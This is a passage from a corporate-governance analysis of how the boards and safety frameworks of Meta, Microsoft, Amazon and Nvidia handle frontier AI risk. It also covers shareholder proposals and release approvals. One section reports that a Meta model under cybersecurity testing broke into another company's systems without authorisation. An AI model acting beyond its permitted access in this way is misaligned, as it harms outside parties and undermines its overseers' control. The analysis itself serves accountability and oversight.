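Alford's past work for Zuckerberg raises a different concern. From 2017 to 2019 she was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation he founded with his wife. She now sits on the Audit & Privacy Committee and chairs the nominations committee, which protects Audit & Privacy members from removal. When the board explained why it considers her independent, it covered eBay's advertising but not her job at the Initiative. That job ended years ago and doesn't disqualify her under Nasdaq's tests, but the court in Marchand took personal loyalties of this kind seriously.

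### The 2026 proposal on AI data

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that often files shareholder proposals, asked Meta for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI. The report would have covered risks to the public and to Meta's finances, what Meta was doing about them, and how it measured whether its efforts worked. The group cited Meta's record on privacy, including a €1.2 billion fine in Europe.

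In its reply, the board called the report unnecessary and wrote that the Audit & Privacy Committee "regularly meets with management on our AI initiatives", including on data and responsible use, and that the Risk & Strategy Committee handles strategic risks from products. The reply goes further than the charter, which doesn't require any meetings about AI. But it doesn't state how many meetings took place or identify anything the committee changed or refused.

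The proposal won about 10% of the votes cast for or against it. Assuming all the ten-vote shares went against it, about 33% of the remaining votes were in favor, close to the 37.6% estimated for a similar proposal at Alphabet. Even if all the remaining votes had been in favor, Zuckerberg's opposition would have defeated the proposal.

### Who can release a risky model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the company's safety framework. Its second version, which Meta published in April 2026 according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, place each model in one of three risk categories, based on tests that are usually run before safeguards are added:

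- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not contribute substantially to any of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. Meta can release it.
- **High:** releasing the model could contribute substantially to such a scenario. Meta can release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** developing the model further could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or releasing it would make one possible in a way that safeguards can't prevent. Meta can continue development only if the risk is "within acceptable levels".

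The same two executives control the release. One passage lets either of them approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The second reading is only slightly safer, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer.

Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the company's effort to catch up with its rivals. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes that effort as a bet of more than $100 billion and reports that Meta's finance chief warned failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang therefore has strong reasons to release models and also the final say on whether they are safe enough.

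The framework gives directors no part in the decision and mentions the board only as the overseer of product and regulatory compliance. Even a critical rating doesn't trigger a report to directors. Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model in April 2026 and released an update to the model on 9 July (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). At that pace, a committee that meets every few months could easily learn about a model only after its release.

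Staff warnings may not reach the board either. Meta is developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework or catastrophic dangers, and the reports will go to Wang, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance team. SB 53's rule on quarterly reports to directors probably covers Meta, so the company should add the board to the recipients.

### The model that entered another company's systems

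On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by an outside testing partner made the incident possible. It was the third such disclosure by an AI company in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

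The Audit & Privacy Committee has the strongest grounds to review a case in which a model under test enters a company's systems without permission. It oversees product compliance in cybersecurity and generative AI, but managers could argue that a model under test is not yet a product. Its responsibility for general legal compliance is a firmer basis for review, since the unauthorized entry may break the law. The Risk & Strategy Committee could also review the case as a question of technology and risk, but its charter doesn't require it to.

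The old charters would have been less open to dispute because they covered AI development and required a yearly review of cybersecurity risks that was not limited to products.

Under the framework, Meta should update the model's published safety report if a major incident materially changes the company's view of the risk. Meta also commits to reporting critical incidents "as appropriate" but doesn't name the board as a recipient. Its published documents don't show whether any director reviewed the August incident, and its next proxy statement is due in spring 2027.

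If the test had instead exposed Facebook users' personal data and created a material privacy risk, managers would have had to brief the Audit & Privacy Committee within the quarter. The outside assessor could then have given the directors its own account without managers present.

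## Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia: AI under public policy, governance or the full board

Microsoft gives its directors more explicit duties on AI than Alphabet or Meta does. According to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025*, issued on 21 October 2025, the full board keeps "direct oversight over AI strategy risk". The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee helps the board oversee the risks from AI governance and regulation, and guides the company's policies and programmes on responsible AI. At Amazon, the committee that picks board candidates also reviews responsible AI, while Nvidia has no committee dedicated to the subject.

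### Microsoft: AI alongside climate, privacy and trade

Microsoft's managers regularly update the public policy committee on the company's ability to "design, build, use, and access AI" responsibly and within the law. The words "design" and "build" cover unreleased models, which Meta's "product compliance" may not. The committee also oversees human rights, national security and the misuse of Microsoft's services, so it would have several reasons to look at a model that helped a customer plan an attack. However, the duty on misuse concerns harm to users, and the victims of an attack may never have used a Microsoft product.

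Microsoft assigns other AI risks to the full board and the Audit Committee. The full board directly oversees cybersecurity. The Audit Committee oversees legal compliance and Microsoft's general risk management process, and reviews a company-wide risk assessment twice a year. It shares oversight of data-centre supply with the public policy committee. Microsoft doesn't explain where AI strategy ends and AI governance begins, and the release of a powerful but risky model could fall under either.

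The board schedules cybersecurity reviews at least every quarter, but Microsoft promises only "regular updates" on AI. The committee has little time for them. It met four times in the year to June 2025, while the Audit Committee met eight times, according to *John Stanton*, a profile of one member by the data vendor Fintool. Microsoft lists ten subjects for the committee, including climate, antitrust, privacy, trade and accessibility. If it divided its time evenly, AI would get less than half a meeting a year. AI's actual share is probably larger, but Microsoft's investor page, *Board of Directors & ESG*, still describes the committee's job as sustainability and social responsibility and doesn't mention AI.

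The committee had five members in October 2025, all independent. Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, chaired it. Catherine MacGregor ran the energy company Engie, Emma Walmsley ran the drug maker GSK, and John Stanton had made his career in mobile phone networks. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, knew the most about AI and had once sat on OpenAI's board. He also had a business tie to Microsoft, which in 2024 hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded, and paid to license its technology.

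Hoffman is leaving the board in December 2026, according to Bishop's *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026), which covers the proxy statement Microsoft filed on 21 October. Walmsley is also leaving and has no disagreement with the company, according to 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026). The committee is therefore losing two of its five members from 2025, including the one with the most experience in AI. The board could appoint its new candidate, John Collison, to the committee. He is president of the payments company Stripe, and his brother Patrick sits on Meta's board.

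Microsoft's directors are better placed than Meta's to resist their chief executive. Every Microsoft share carries one vote, so Satya Nadella, who is both chairman and chief executive, cannot decide board elections. The lead independent director, Sandra Peterson, has final say over the board's agenda and can authorise outside advisers who report directly to the board.

Directors have no required role in releasing a model, however. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 covers risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Staff rate a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft will deploy the model only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium or below. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development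 and deployment, which doesn't need the committee's approval either.

The framework became more important in November 2025, when Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". Until then, the company had relied mostly on OpenAI for its most capable models.

### Misuse that Microsoft did not detect

A dispute over Microsoft's work for the Israeli military gives some evidence of what managers can tell the committee. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by critics of the company, reports that Microsoft at first failed to find any misuse of its technology. A second review, after press reports, found that the military had used Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. In a shareholder proposal posted by IPJC (2026), the filers stress that the Guardian discovered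 the misuse, using information that Microsoft said it could not access. Microsoft ended one contract with a military unit.

Microsoft could have the same difficulty with frontier AI. A customer that runs a model on rented servers may keep its data private, for good reasons, and Microsoft may learn of a dangerous use only after harm has occurred. A committee that relies on managers' updates would learn of it even later. Directors could ask which misuse the company cannot detect, and consider the answer in deciding whether to offer a model.

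The proposal asked for a report on how well Microsoft prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. It won 26.34% of the vote in December 2025, according to *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, a page from PRI, a UN-backed investor network. The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza related human rights review proposal* (2025) reports that Microsoft's board had called the report unnecessary because the company already had a "robust" programme and outside evaluations of it. The proposal is on the ballot again for 8 December 2026. Its filers now hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million a year earlier.

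Support for other AI proposals has varied widely. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* records 36.19% support for a 2024 request about the improper use of outside data in AI, close to the estimated support for similar proposals among Alphabet's and Meta's ordinary shareholders. In 2025 a request about AI tools for oil and gas companies won 8.75%, according to PRI's *Report on AI and Machine Learning Tools for Oil and Gas Development*. A request about political and religious bias in generative AI won 0.69%, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*. All three proposals asked for reports and would not have changed any committee's duties.

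Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to question the board by filing proposals through 2027, even if the SEC drops the federal rule, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

### Is a public policy committee the right place?

The main argument for Microsoft's choice is that its public policy committee already deals with harm to people outside the company. An audit committee usually looks first at the company's accounts and legal exposure, and a model can endanger the public long before it affects either. Directors who handle human rights and national security should find it natural to ask who might get hurt. They also follow regulation, which increasingly covers safety testing.

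The same committee reviews Microsoft's public policy agenda and its relations with governments. When a safety law is proposed, its members may first consider how the company could influence it, and be slower to ask whether Microsoft should already be doing what the law would require. Public policy committees also tend to attract people with experience in government and business, who may struggle to challenge an engineer's account of a test.

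A lack of expertise is easier to fix, because a board can appoint a technical member or pay for advice. The division between governance and strategy is more serious. If the committee reviews the responsible-AI programme while the full board discusses products and investment, the directors who know most about the safeguards may have little influence over how fast the company moves. Microsoft could address this by requiring the committee's written opinion before the board approves any plan for a model that reaches a high or critical rating.

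### Amazon: responsible AI in the governance committee

Amazon's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee lists a review of responsible AI development and governance among its recent work, but this doesn't oblige it to repeat the review. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement*, issued on 9 April 2026, describes the committee's continuing duty more generally, as overseeing "policies and initiatives relating to corporate social responsibility" and the related risks. That description is broad enough to include AI as well as charitable giving, which Amazon cites as an example.

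Andrew Ng, one of the strongest AI experts on any of the five boards, sits on the committee. He led the Google Brain project, was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and has written or co-written more than 200 research papers. Amazon says he supports the board's oversight of AI risks. Jamie Gorelick, the lead independent director, is also a member. She was deputy attorney general and general counsel of the Defense Department, which is useful experience for questions about weapons and national security.

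Ng can understand a dangerous-capability test, but he is a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he later argued against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He runs a fund that builds AI companies and leads or chairs several other AI businesses. None of this disqualifies him, and a sceptic may ask better questions than a director who accepts every warning. But the committee would benefit from a second expert who takes severe risks more seriously.

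Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-author of a book on how AI is changing society, would be an obvious candidate for the nominating committee. He instead chairs the Security Committee, which deals with cybersecurity and data protection, and sits on the committee for pay and leadership. The security role puts him in a good position to oversee the response if a model under test attacks another company's systems, as happened at Google and Meta. But the nominating committee has the clearer claim to oversee the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

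The Security Committee's work also overlaps with AI safety, because a model that finds software weaknesses well can help both attackers and defenders. Amazon could have the two committees review cyber tests together. But the board is losing some relevant knowledge, because Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Amazon on 7 April 2026 that he would not stand for re-election.

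Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, has a more obvious conflict than Ng. He co-founded an AI company, Project Prometheus, in February 2025 and has been its co-chief executive since that November. He sits on no board committee, which is a good reason to have a committee of independent directors examine AI risks before the full board does. Bezos and the chief executive, Andy Jassy, can still take part when the full board takes up a question.

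### Who approves Amazon's models

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, sets thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research. When a model crosses a threshold, the evaluators report this to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders use the evaluation to decide whether to release the model, and they must approve the safeguards first.

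Amazon's process includes the chief security officer, which improves on Meta's arrangement, where the executive in charge of AI has the final say. But it doesn't require anyone to consult the nominating committee, so directors might not learn that a model had passed a threshold until after managers had approved its release.

The framework also covers only a limited part of Amazon's influence on AI. Through its Bedrock service, Amazon offers more than 50 models, some made by other companies, to over 100,000 business customers. It also makes AI chips and is a major investor in Anthropic. A committee that reviewed only Amazon's own models would miss the risks from other companies' models that Amazon hosts or whose developers depend on its data centres.

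### The AFL-CIO proposal and the campaign against directors

In 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, asked Amazon to commission an outside assessment of whether its committee structure was suitable for overseeing AI. The board opposed the proposal and shareholders rejected it. The proposal asked for less than Alphabet's Proposal 12, because the board could still have kept its structure or chosen any other. An outside assessor might have asked why Amazon's two leading computer scientists sit on different committees, and who reviews a risk that concerns both committees.

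None of the four shareholder proposals on Amazon's 2026 ballot concerned the board's oversight of AI. Two were about climate commitments and one was about charities. The fourth was for an independent chair, which would have removed Bezos from that role and so affected AI oversight indirectly.

Some investors objected that Amazon had excluded other proposals, and campaigned against members of the nominating committee. Opposing directors is one of the few options left to supporters of an excluded proposal, but it is a crude one, because the board can't tell whether a vote against Ng expresses anger about excluded proposals, doubts about his view of AI risk, or both.

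The campaign also exposes a weakness in giving AI oversight to a governance committee. That committee normally recommends how a board should organise itself, so its members would be judging their own work if investors complained about AI oversight. But it can recruit directors with the right expertise, which Microsoft's public policy committee cannot do. Nasdaq's nomination rules and the SEC's disclosure rules also subject it to more outside scrutiny than an optional committee gets. These advantages would matter more if the committee had a lasting duty to review dangerous capabilities and received scheduled reports from managers.

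### Nvidia: overseeing a supplier

In 2025 Nvidia's board had three standing committees, for audit, pay, and nominations and governance, but none dedicated to AI or risk. Any AI risk that a board has not delegated stays with all its directors, which makes some sense for Nvidia. Data-centre products brought in $115.2 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue in the year to January 2025, so an AI committee would have had to cover most of the business.

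In 2025 the members of Nvidia's board with scientific training also included John Dabiri, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Ellen Ochoa, a former astronaut with a doctorate in electrical engineering who once ran NASA's Johnson Space Center. Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive, knows the technology better than almost any director at the other four companies. He is also responsible for selling it, so the independent directors need time and their own information to question him.

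Nvidia's largest influence on advanced-AI risk comes through its customers. Its directors have no say in whether OpenAI or Meta releases a model trained on Nvidia's chips, but they can decide whom the company sells to, what it asks of buyers, how hard it looks for diverted chips and which AI developers it invests in. A safety framework that starts with model tests doesn't cover any of these decisions.

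Export controls are the clearest case, because they are binding law. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed for that market, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of more advanced Nvidia chips. The department's case was against the accused smugglers, but directors who ignored repeated warnings of this kind would risk liability under Delaware's duty of oversight, because the risk is central to the business and the law is clear.

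An audit committee can reasonably check compliance with such rules, but it is less suited to deciding what Nvidia should do beyond them. For example, some US lawmakers want advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location. Nvidia has publicly opposed building in "kill switches" that could disable chips remotely, arguing that they would create weaknesses hackers could exploit. That is a serious objection, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign customers trust. Independent directors should hear from outside security experts before accepting management's view.

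Lawful customers are a harder problem, because an American company could buy thousands of chips and train a dangerous model without breaking any export rule. Nvidia could ask its biggest buyers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. But it would risk losing sales, since Google and Amazon make competing chips, and it has little ability to check what happens inside a customer's data centre. A requirement limited to the few buyers capable of training frontier models would be more practical than policing every sale, though only the board has the authority to insist on it if the sales team objects.

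Nvidia also releases its own models, including the Nemotron family, and often publishes their weights, the numerical values that let others run and modify a model. The company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so any check by directors would have to happen before release.

Nvidia's safety framework, the Frontier AI Risk Assessment, sorts models into five risk levels. At the second-highest level, the head of the business unit must approve a detailed assessment. At the highest, an independent committee must give approval, and Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. This separates the riskiest decisions from the team that built the model, but the ethics committee is not a board committee. The board could require managers to tell the independent directors about any model at the top two levels before publishing its weights.
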